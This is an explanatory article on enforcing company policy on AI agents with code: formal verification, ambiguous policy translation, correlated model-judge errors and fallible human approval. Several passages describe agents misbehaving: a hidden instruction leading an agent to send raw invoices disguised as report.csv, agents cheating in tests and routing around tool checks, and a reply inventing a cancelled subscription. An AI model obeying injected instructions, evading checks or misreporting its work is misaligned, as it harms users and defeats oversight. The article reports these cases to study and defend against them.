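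Regulators have since published more specific material for bank examiners. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In November, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examining how national banks use AI. The title follows a recent executive order that uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

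*US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that the OCC framework isn't legally binding either, though banks usually follow such guidance closely. Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that banks may classify a use of AI by its possible consequences, how much agency it gives the software, and how closely people oversee it, with less weight on the system's technical sophistication.

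The same language model could belong in different risk classes within one bank, depending on its authority and how its work is checked. It has little authority if it only fills in a payment form, which code and an employee then each check for mistakes. If it can approve and release the payment, it has much more authority, and the bank would have reason to impose stricter controls.

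## Who turns a written policy into code, and how is the translation checked?

Programmers and policy staff have usually written the rules together, but language models can now produce most of the first draft. Software can check whether the draft contradicts itself and whether the finished code follows it. A person who understands the policy must still confirm that the rules mean what its writers intended, and people make mistakes. In one experiment with bankruptcy law, only two of 15 teams produced a tool with the right structure.

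FORGE's developers wrote its rules themselves. At the tourism company, a model drafts each condition tree and managers publish it. The steps are much the same in both cases.

### From a sentence to a rule

An, Bayless and colleagues, mainly at Amazon Web Services, translated the airline Ryanair's refund policy into logic in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Their case study shows what most of the steps involve.

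Translating a policy starts with choosing variables, the named facts that the rules will test. For Ryanair, these include whether the flight operated, whether the passenger travelled and what caused the disruption. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) uses several models to translate sentences into a logic for rules about the order of events. It found that missing variables were the main obstacle to formalising driving law. The list can be long. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) used 85 variables to express 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine.

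Each sentence then becomes a formal condition. Ryanair's policy begins by ruling out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. A later passage allows refunds in special circumstances, including when the airline refuses to let a passenger board. In simplified form:

```
flight_operated and not passenger_travelled  =>  not refund_eligible
reason = denied_boarding                     =>  refund_eligible
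```

These two rules conflict when the airline turns a passenger away and the plane leaves, because the first forbids a refund and the second requires one. A human reader would treat the second as an exception to the first, but the model that translated the policy did not link the two rules. Amazon's software detected the contradiction, and a person could then add the exception to the first rule.

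Gaps are harder to find than conflicts. Ryanair's policy did not make clear what happens if someone dies on the day of travel rather than before it. A translator can also skip a sentence without triggering an error message. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) had three Claude models formalise restrictions on access to documents. Opus 5.5 wrote a rule for one restriction in a helpdesk policy that Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 both skipped.

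The next step is to test the rules on cases, and the expected answers have to come from the written policy. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) translated access policies into rules and loaded them into software from NIST, the US standards agency. The software gave the expected answer to all 390 test requests, but the researchers had worked out those answers from the translated rules. The software could not check conditions, so it granted every conditional permission at all times, and 98 of the 715 permissions (13.7%) gave more access than the written policy did. A stricter version also passed all 390 tests, although it refused 23 of the requests that the first had granted.

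Someone responsible for the policy then reads the rules and approves them. Amazon's software displays the rules in plain "if … then" sentences, which fixed templates produce, so no model can introduce a mistake at this stage. Reading every rule is still a lot of work for a large policy. When An and colleagues ran the software on a 274-page document, it produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

Finally, the company has to keep each version of the rules with the dates when it applied. Suppose the retailer shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 on 1 June. The new policy has to state which limit applies to a kettle delivered on 20 May, and an auditor who reviews a refund for that kettle a year later will need both versions of the rules.

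### How Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks work

Amazon sells this kind of translation as Automated Reasoning checks, a part of its Bedrock Guardrails service that tests whether a chatbot's answers agree with a company's policy. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) described the method in the first version of a paper, and An and colleagues reported on the public service in a later version.

Before any customer asks a question, a model splits the policy into passages and translates each into variables and rules. Software merges variables that appear to mean the same thing and looks for contradictions. Staff can then edit and test the rules.

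When the chatbot answers a question, three models separately translate the question and answer into logic. A solver checks whether the translations mean the same thing, even if they look different. By default, all three must agree. The solver then compares the answer with the policy's rules and returns one of seven results:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The rules guarantee that the answer is right |
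| Invalid | The rules contradict the answer |
| Satisfiable | The answer could be right or wrong, depending on facts nobody has supplied |
| Impossible | The stated facts contradict the rules |
| Translation ambiguous | The models' translations do not agree closely enough |
| No translations | Some or all of the text does not fit the policy's variables |
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long |

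A solver can find possibilities that a model overlooks. In one example, a park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough. The total comes to $35.75, so the chatbot answers no, and both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 judged that answer valid.

The solver found that visitors can get in for less by buying credits, which cost 60 cents each and are worth a dollar at the gate. A senior who buys 15 credits pays about $35.34 in total, even though using credits limits the discount to 25%. The service therefore returned "Satisfiable" instead of "Valid", with one example of a visitor who gets in and one of a visitor who doesn't.

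### What 99% soundness leaves out

An and colleagues report that the service is more than 99% sound, by which they mean that fewer than 1% of all checks end in a wrong approval. A checker that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure.

They tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, three times each. Of the 1,689 checks, 1,131 involved a valid answer and 558 did not:

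| Method | Soundness | Valid answers approved | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, all three translations must agree | 99.4% | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) | 10 of 179 (5.6%) |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 98.4% | 317 of 1,131 (28.0%) | 27 of 344 (7.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 97.1% | 622 of 1,131 (55.0%) | 49 of 671 (7.3%) |

The service failed to approve 962 of the 1,131 valid answers, or 85%. These include answers it left undecided and answers it wrongly marked as contradicting the policy, but An and colleagues do not say how many fell into each group.

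Much of the service's advantage in soundness comes from approving fewer answers. Of the answers it approved, 5.6% were invalid, compared with 7.3% for the single model acting as judge, which approved nearly four times as many valid answers. A third of the benchmark's answers were invalid, so both error rates would probably be lower for a chatbot that is right more often.

A low approval rate may be acceptable if handling unapproved answers takes little time or effort. An and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can rewrite an answer using the solver's feedback, or pass the question to a person. In a test with policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the service's approval rate from 9% to 46%. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, so repeated rewriting could mean a long wait.

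The benchmark used rules that no person had reviewed. Human review helped in the Ryanair case study. The unreviewed rules approved 11 of the 44 valid test statements and two of the 18 others. After several hours of human revision, they approved 20 of the 44 and none of the 18. Only about a third of the tests were held out during the revision, so the improvement might be smaller on new questions.

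### VeriGuard writes the policy as a program

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, use a model to write code that checks an agent's actions, then try to prove that the code is correct. The process has four stages:

1. A model turns a written safety request into a Python function and a set of formal constraints on what the function must do.
2. VeriGuard looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible interpretation itself.
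3. VeriGuard generates tests, and a model repairs the code when it fails them.
4. A program verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the code always meets the constraints. If the proof fails, the model revises the code or the constraints.

The proof has a standard form:

```
{conditions before}  policy code  {conditions after}
```

It shows that if the first conditions hold before the code runs, the second will hold after it has run. For the retailer, the first condition might be that a refund exceeds $200, and the second that the code has not approved the refund automatically.

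Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on a benchmark of attacks against agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, 51.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 42.1% of its tasks. With VeriGuard, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks. A simpler guard that had a model judge each action directly also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 40.2% of its tasks.

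These results don't show that formal verification caused the improvement. When the researchers added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, the attack rate reached zero before that stage. Much of the gain in completed tasks may come from telling the agent which rule it broke and asking for a new plan. When VeriGuard only stopped the tool call, without explanation, the agent completed 44.6% of its tasks.

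On a set of web tasks with access rules, VeriGuard with GPT-4.1 blocked every forbidden action, but about 9% of the actions it blocked were permitted.

Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantee depends on the user checking the constraints, because a model wrote them. *interwhen* (2026) depends on the same kind of check. There, a model writes a specification from the policy, then produces code with a proof that the code is consistent with the specification. If the model misreads the policy when it writes the specification, the code can faithfully reproduce the mistake.

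### A proposal for financial agents

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a similar system for financial agents using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Compliance staff would write limits in English, and Aristotle, a theorem-proving model from the company Harmonic, would translate them into Lean. Each trade would go ahead only if Lean could verify the claim that it obeys the rules.

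The system is a proposal with a public demonstration, and Rashie reports no measurements of how accurately it translates policies. The quoted speed of five microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for access rules. The first phase of Rashie's plan would run the system in the background and compare its decisions with those of human compliance reviewers. Until someone has done that, the paper has little basis for its claim that a firm using the finished system would be "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations".

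One of Rashie's examples is a rule against trades that exceed 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Lean would accept the rule whether the limit applies to each trade or to the day's total. If it applies to each trade, an agent could make ten trades of 9% each and commit 90% of the capital in a day, though the second of those trades would already break a limit on the day's total.

Rashie expects Aristotle to correct its translations whenever Lean rejects them. That would remove faulty logic, but Lean would still accept a consistent rule that nobody intended. Rashie also warns that an attacker who could influence the translation might get Lean to approve a forbidden trade.

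### One sentence with two correct programs

A proof can show that code meets a formal specification, but not that the specification matches what the policy's writers meant, because their intention is not written in logic.

Ryanair's policy contains a good example. One sentence offers a possible refund to passengers whose departure is at least five hours late. An and colleagues point out that it does not make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight also qualify. Both readings are easy to encode:

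```
A:  refund_eligible if and only if delay_hours >= 5
B:  refund_eligible if and only if delay_hours >= 5 and not passenger_travelled
```

Suppose a passenger waits six hours and then flies. Program A grants a refund and program B refuses it, but a verifier could prove that each program meets its own specification.

The rest of the policy doesn't settle the question. Other passages state that the passenger must not have travelled. The policy's writers may have left that condition out here on purpose, or they may have thought it was obvious, so someone at Ryanair has to decide whether it applies.

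The park example also depends on an ambiguous sentence. The tax applies to "the final expense", which An and colleagues read as the amount the visitor spends, including the discounted price of the credits. If the tax applied to the full admission fee instead, the senior would owe about $35.94 with credits and $35.75 without them, and the chatbot's original answer, that $35.40 is not enough, would be right.

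Software can help find ambiguous sentences. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* has a model translate the same requirement repeatedly at a high temperature, so that alternative readings are more likely to appear. NeuroSTAR compares the formulas that different models produce. Its creators also removed 48% of the examples in existing benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies, which suggests that many published accuracy scores were measured against doubtful answers.

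*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett) tests another method on two Texas legal codes. A model translates a sentence into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A formal tool checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they aren't, at least one of the translations is wrong.

However, agreement is weaker evidence. If the model translated Ryanair's sentence into program A, it might translate the program back as "anyone delayed by five hours gets a refund, whether or not they flew". That sentence is clear, so the model would probably produce program A again, even if Ryanair had meant B. Three models could also agree on A because they make the same assumption.

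According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a complete check would have to show that the written policy and the code give the same decision in every situation the system could reach. Nobody can test this directly, because the written policy is ambiguous and any automatic judge of its meaning could be wrong. The paper treats reliable policy translation as an open research problem.

### Different teams, same law

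People also translate the same rules differently when they work by hand. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 teams the same short passage of US bankruptcy law. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team built a tool to tell people whether the passage applied to their debts.

The passage lists kinds of debt that bankruptcy usually does not cancel, including debts from fraud, child support and student loans. Courts agree that each debt needs a separate decision. Only two of the 15 tools handled this correctly, one from each kind of team. Some tools stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so the user never learned about possible relief from student debt. Other teams believed that people could escape debts from fraud by enrolling at a university, and built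 that into their tools.

The law students generally understood the passage, but the code often didn't reflect their understanding. They wrote outlines or flowcharts that left out what to do when someone had several debts, and their partners guessed. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

The passage also contains a phrase that needs interpretation. Bankruptcy can cancel student debt if repayment would cause "undue hardship", and US courts use two different standards to decide when it does. The teams dealt with the phrase in different ways:

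| Treatment of "undue hardship" | Computer scientists only | With a law student |
|---|---|---|
| Left the user to interpret it | 6 | 0 |
| Used a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Ignored it and treated all student debt as permanent | 1 | 0 |
| Turned a court standard into strict rules | 0 | 5 |
| Referred the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

Law students made their teams more aware of the ambiguity in the law, but most of those teams removed it by writing code that was harsher than the law. The participants did not recognise the errors in their tools.

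The teams were mostly students and took about three hours on average, including a warm-up exercise. Professional teams with more time might do better, and Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to large commercial projects. Even so, the mistakes about separate debts involved law that courts agree on, so choosing a clear rule did not guarantee a correct translation.

In an Australian experiment in late 2020, even people with legal training translated the same law into very different code. Three research assistants independently encoded the same four sections of the country's Copyright Act. On average, any two of them shared only 4% of their terms and none of their rules. They then met for two hours to agree on terms before separately encoding three other sections. This time they shared 58% of their terms but only 1% of their rules. Tidying up names and formatting afterwards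 raised the overlap in rules to 17% for the first set of sections and 39% for the second.

These percentages compare how the code was written, and two rules can look different but always give the same result. Some differences did affect the meaning, though. One participant combined "research or study" into a single term, although an Australian court had considered the two words separately. Agreeing on the variables in advance probably helped, but the experiment had only three participants and used different sections each time. In *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, Bhuiyan, Governatori and Saqi report that a more structured method significantly improved on the results of an earlier experiment.

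### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a wrong rule to hundreds of thousands of people. It compared welfare records with tax records and issued debts to people who appeared to have received too much. Welfare entitlement depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax records covered longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme therefore assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight.

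Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging the year's income would assign A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. The calculation could then produce a debt, even though the person earned nothing while claiming benefits.

The law did not allow the government to establish a debt from averaged income alone, even if the software did this arithmetic perfectly and gave the same result every time. A test that compared the code with its specification would have passed, because the mistake was in the specification. The resulting class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

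Better translation software might not have prevented this. Escher and colleagues cite later assessments that attributed the scheme's design partly to a wish to be "tough on welfare" and reduce spending. The developers could have followed standards that lawyers and officials presented, but they prioritized an efficient design that saved the government money.

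## Where does judgment about meaning enter the enforcement itself?

Judgment about meaning enters enforcement whenever a rule tests a value that a language model or a person had to interpret. If the interpretation is wrong, code can apply the rule perfectly and still reach the wrong decision. A second model or a human reviewer will catch some of these errors, but fewer than one might expect. In one experiment, people approved about a quarter of an agent's unsafe requests even when they used the most helpful of four approval screens.

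### Six entry points

A model's reading often enters as a fact extracted from text. One of FORGE's airline rules blocks a booking with checked bags unless the customer asked for them. In simplified form:

```
Deny(a) :- Books(a), has_checked_bags(a), not UserRequestedBags().
```

If a customer writes "I'll have my skis with me", some software has to decide whether that is a request for a bag. The rest of the rule is exact. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the facts given to the rule are faithful, because the rule works the same way however the software obtained them.

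Other rules depend on a category, such as "faulty" for the kettle or "business purpose" for a dinner that Ramp's agent reviews. FORGE can also call a language model from inside a rule. In one demonstration, a manager's agent asks an employee's private agent whether the employee is free this week. A rule forbids the reply from giving reasons, and a model checks the reply. It caught a first draft that mentioned doctor's appointments and a failed client pitch, and the second draft gave only the free times. Palumbo and colleagues call this kind of check "inherently probabilistic", and they have not measured how often it fails under attack.

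Matching a name to a record also requires interpretation, though it looks more mechanical. The tourism company's customers use nicknames for places, and a model matches those nicknames to catalogue entries. According to Zhang and colleagues, the database rejects duplicate names and staff review new entries. These checks prevent the model from billing for an attraction that doesn't exist, but the model can still pick the wrong one.

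The model may also choose which rule applies, as when it selects a path through one of the tourism company's condition trees. A group can qualify for several prices at once, and the order often lacks the proof needed for a discount. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking such paths "needs additional proof" so that an operator must confirm them.

Judgment also enters through a cut-off on a model's score. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* explains that Amazon's policy checker gives a definite result only if confidence in the translation reaches a threshold, and otherwise returns "ambiguous". Comparing the score with the threshold takes no judgment, but someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and the score has to be a meaningful measure of that doubt.

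When a score is close to a threshold, a small numerical error can also change the outcome. According to Bray and colleagues, if a computed score is never more than *η* away from the exact one, the outcome is safe when the computed score is more than *η* from the threshold. With a threshold of 0.80 and an error of up to 0.03, only scores above 0.83 or below 0.77 are safe. For a ranked list, the scores on either side of the cut-off have to differ by more than 2*η*. These margins protect against rounding errors but not against a confidence figure that a model has made up.

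Finally, exceptions may require judgment. Some simulated airline customers keep asking FORGE's agent for one, but the rules apply no matter how often they ask. A real airline might want to make an exception for a bereaved passenger, and then someone has to judge the case. Code can still control who makes that judgment. In another FORGE demonstration, a client can see data from an unreleased project only if the log contains a vice-president's approval.

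### Five facts at 98% accuracy

Suppose a rule needs five facts and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that all five are right is 0.98 multiplied by itself five times:

```
0.98^5 = 0.904        1 - 0.904 = 0.096
```

About 10% of cases contain at least one wrong input, even though the rule runs perfectly. To cut that to 1%, the model would have to get each fact right about 99.8% of the time.

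The result changes if the errors tend to occur together, or if some facts come from a system of record:

| Where the five facts come from | Cases with a wrong input |
|---|---|
| All from the model, errors never in the same case | 10.0% |
| All from the model, errors independent | 9.6% |
| All from the model, errors always in the same cases | 2.0% |
| Two from the model with independent errors, three from accurate records | 4.0% |

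Errors often occur together. A blurred screenshot can spoil the date, the group size and the product name at once. As a result, fewer cases contain errors, but those that do contain more of them.

The last row resembles the kettle refund. The model supplies the order number and the reason, while the delivery date, price and earlier refunds come from records.

Some wrong inputs don't change the decision. If the retailer requires a fault only for returns after 14 days, mislabelling whether a kettle returned on day ten is faulty makes no difference. The percentages are therefore upper limits on the rate of wrong decisions caused by wrong inputs.

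Averages can also hide errors concentrated in one group. The drug company's deviation tool looked for words such as "sterile", so its errors clustered at a site that didn't make sterile products. A model that is 98% accurate overall could still be wrong about most cases from one small site.

### Why some terms resist definition

It isn't always clear what being right 98% of the time would mean. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general terms have an "open texture", meaning that they apply clearly to familiar cases and uncertainly to others. In his example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a child's electric toy car.

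Hart argued that better drafting can't remove this uncertainty, because rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts and because their aims are partly unsettled until a new case makes them choose. Whoever banned vehicles from the park wanted it quiet, but hadn't decided how much quiet to give up for children with toy cars.

The same thing happens with "faulty". The retailer could define it as "does not work as described", which settles the case of a leaking kettle, but if a kettle boils well and whistles louder than its owner expected, someone has to interpret "as described". A model will label that kettle either faulty or not faulty. If the retailer has never decided what it wants in such cases, the model's label sets the policy, and there is no correct answer to measure the model's accuracy against.

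Even so, a company can choose how much to decide in advance. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what they require. A ban on driving above 55 miles an hour is a rule because lawmakers chose the number beforehand, whereas a ban on "excessive speed" is a standard because a court works out what is excessive afterward.

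Rules take more work to write than standards but less work to follow and apply. A rule is therefore worth the effort when the same situation comes up often, since one decision replaces thousands. By this reasoning, the retailer should write a detailed rule for late returns and leave goodwill payments for rare disasters to judgment. Language models change this tradeoff by making a standard much easier to apply to each case, but they don't help customers know in advance how a case will turn out.

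### What a cruder rule costs

An organisation can avoid the judgment by replacing the standard with a simpler rule. Ramp's *It's time to rewrite your expense policy for AI* recommends replacing words such as "reasonable" with dollar amounts. Of the 10,000 customer policies it is based on, only 66% set a daily limit for meals and 7% set one for flights. Companies with vague policies had about twice as many expenses sent to a person.

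Those figures come from the company that sells the software, and companies with clear policies may differ in other ways. Fewer escalations also don't prove that the decisions were better.

Ramp acknowledges that a simple limit can give the wrong result. A flat cap of $50 a day on meals penalises an employee who pays for a legitimate group dinner, but misses one who dines alone and abuses the allowance while staying under the cap. Limits that ignore taxes, tips and local prices also flag honest expenses.

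More detail can fix some of this. Ramp's own limit is the US government's travel allowance for each city plus 10%, and code can look that up. Kaplow treated a rule's level of detail as a separate choice, so a rule need not be crude. But separate limits for client dinners and solo lunches again require a judgment about which kind of meal it was. Ramp also found that its agent was unsure more often when a policy had six or more spending categories, or only one or two, than when it had three to five.

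### Confirmation, quotations and refusal

Asking the user is the easiest way to check a reading, and it works best when the fact in question is what the user wants. A customer with two recent orders can say which one contains the kettle. Asking is weak when the customer gains from a particular answer, since nearly everyone who wants a refund will confirm that the kettle is faulty.

The confirmation also has to apply to the action that follows. FORGE's airline rules accept a "yes" from anywhere in the earlier conversation and don't tie it to a particular reservation, so a customer who agreed to change one booking could satisfy the condition for another. Its stricter retail rules accept an earlier confirmation only if the agent's proposal named the same order and details.

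Quoted evidence, which the tourism system and Ramp's agent both supply, makes a reading quicker to check. Code can confirm that a quotation appears in the source, which rules out invented evidence, but it can't confirm that the quotation supports the conclusion. For example, "Dinner with clients" would pass the check if it appeared in an expense note, even if the guests were the employee's relatives.

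Refusing by default works well when facts are missing. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that returns "unknown" when its record of an agent's earlier steps is incomplete. Their gate blocks actions marked unknown as well as forbidden ones. In tests with one agent, the gate cut the share of runs that ended in a harmful effect from 43.3% to 5.0%, with little loss of legitimate work.

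Refusal by default works only when something gives the agent a reason for doubt. In an example from Ramp, an employee attached a golf receipt to the wrong transaction, and Ramp's agent answered that it wasn't sure and explained why. If the receipt had been from a plausible but wrong restaurant, the agent might have had no reason for doubt and so might not have refused.

### Why a second model adds less than it seems to

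Two readings are better than one if their errors are independent. If each reading is wrong 2% of the time, both would be wrong in 0.04% of cases. But if the second model repeats half of the first model's mistakes, the two would agree on a wrong answer in 1% of cases, 25 times as many.

Models do make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

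```
votes = k / (1 + (k - 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18
```

Here *k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation. Adding more similar models can't raise the total above 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On a second set of sentences, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 points. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so agreement may be a more reliable sign of a correct answer in easier work.

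A test with legal questions had a similar result. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Better models may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from two companies were confident in the wrong answers they shared, so a confidence threshold would have let many of those answers through.

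A second source of information is more useful than a second reader of the same source. If a message doesn't mention that the customer has a military ID, every model that reads it will miss that fact. A photograph of the kettle or a technician's test can reveal things the message leaves out.

Disagreement between models is still useful because it shows a person where to look. When Amazon's checker finds several valid readings of an answer, it can return them with up to two scenarios in which they differ, according to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckTranslationAmbiguousFinding*.

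### What a model judge missed in refund cases

Some companies have a model judge an agent's finished work. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested how much such a judge detects on a simulated support desk that handles refunds. A fixed script handled each case correctly, and software then planted one fault in copies of those runs. This gave 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones, all with known answers.

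A model with 14 billion parameters judged the runs in two ways. In one, it saw only the customer's request and the final reply. In the other, it saw every step and had instructions to check each one. A simple program with eight rules also checked the runs:

| Planted fault | Eight coded rules flagged | Model saw only the reply | Model checked every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of the refund policy | 0% | 34% | 100% |
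| Looked up the policy for an invented product | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| Refunded without checking eligibility | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| Refunded an unauthorised amount | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Stopped before finishing | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | 0% | 50% | 18% |
| No fault (false alarms) | 0% | 33% | 0% |

The middle column shows how misleading a detection rate can be. The first four faults leave the reply unchanged, so a judge that sees only the reply can't possibly detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of them, because it flagged many correct refunds too. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the rate at which the judge flags the matching clean runs:

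```
real detection = share of faulty runs flagged - share of their clean versions flagged
```

The answer is zero for all four faults. A company that tested this judge only on bad refunds might have concluded that it caught three-quarters of the unauthorised amounts.

The judge that checked every step did far better, but the coded rules also caught three of the four faults it caught every time, at almost no cost. The judge's main advantage was in catching the repeated order lookup. Mohammadi later wrote a ninth rule that catches this fault, though it also produced many flags on a real agent's runs.

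Invented promises were the fault whose detection most required understanding the text, and the model acting as judge usually missed them. It flagged a made-up voucher eight times out of eight, but caught the other three invented sentences only once in 42 attempts. In one run, the reply claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The judge found every step correct and passed the run with 92% confidence. Taking a majority of three judgments tripled the cost and brought no measurable gain, mostly because the judge missed the same faults each time.

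The experiment covers one simulated desk and two small models, the second of which flagged nearly everything. Larger models may read replies more carefully. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. When the 14-billion-parameter model ran the desk itself, the coded rules and outcome check found problems in 13 of 60 runs, and the step-by-step judge flagged only six of those 13.

### How reliably people review an agent's requests

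Passing a case to a person is the usual last resort, but how well it works depends on what that person sees. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the person reviewing the request can't tell from it that the file contains raw invoices.

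They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
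| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

With an ordinary prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. More information helped but doubled the time each decision took. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. The volunteers were unpaid and had nothing at stake, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. Unsafe requests are also much rarer in real work, which could make reviewers less alert than they were in the study.

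Repeated reviewing seems to make people more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code or justified trust could explain some of this shift.

Escalating more cases can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second reviewer will probably be clicking "approve" automatically by the time a malicious action arrives. Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of the reports, the user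 had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

Experienced reviewers look for shortcuts too. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers, 12 of them at one large company. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. A reviewer who relies on automatic checks adds little protection against the errors those checks can't detect.

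A company can measure whether its reviewers are checking the agent's proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends sending them proposals with serious planted errors, and having software block those proposals before they take effect. It also recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit a proposal. If reviewers approve everything as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy allows.

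### When the log is complete but the input was a guess

Interpreted facts are easy to overlook afterwards, because a log can record them in the same way as facts from a database. Suppose the retailer's log for the kettle contains these lines:

```
account matches login      true
days since delivery        19
earlier refunds            0
reason                     faulty
decision                   refund $64
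```

An auditor could rerun the rule and get the same decision every time. But the label "faulty" might be based only on five words in a customer's message, and the log doesn't show that a model interpreted them.

A longer log can have the same weakness. Ramp's activity feed records the agent's recommendation, its reasons, the policy text it cited, the version of the policy and any override by a reviewer. For the dinner with the cousins, every entry would be present and would support the approval, and nothing would distinguish the false statement in the employee's note from the other details.

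The retailer could add a source to every line:

```
days since delivery        19        order record
reason                     faulty    model's reading of "leaks all over the counter"
```

The retailer could also find out which readings decided the outcome. Because the rule is ordinary code, it can be rerun with "faulty" changed to "not faulty". At 19 days the refund becomes a refusal, so the decision depended on the model's reading, but at ten days the customer gets the refund either way. A reviewer with time for only a few cases a day would do better to start with the refunds that become refusals in this test.

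## Will the division hold as agents become more capable?

The division will probably hold where code protects what an agent could damage, such as a payment account or a database. It is weaker where code checks only the tools an agent is supposed to use, because capable agents can find other routes to the same result. Newer models tend to cheat less, but even the best-scoring model in a recent public test cheated occasionally, and agents now take more actions on more systems.

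### The case for judgment

A good enough model might not need the division. It would follow the rules without code to enforce them, and it would handle unforeseen cases better than code can. Suppose a retailer learns that a kettle it sells is a fire hazard, and a customer asks for a refund on day 31. Code that enforces a 30-day limit would refuse. A model that understands why the limit exists could recognise that the retailer never meant it to apply to dangerous goods.

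OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) gives a similar reason for relying on judgment. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. As models take more consequential actions, OpenAI wants them to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

According to the constitution for Claude that Anthropic introduced in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), a rigid rule can fail in an unforeseen case, and training a model to follow one can also teach it the wrong lesson. For example, if Anthropic trained Claude to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses their feelings, even when that doesn't serve the person, Claude might learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping.

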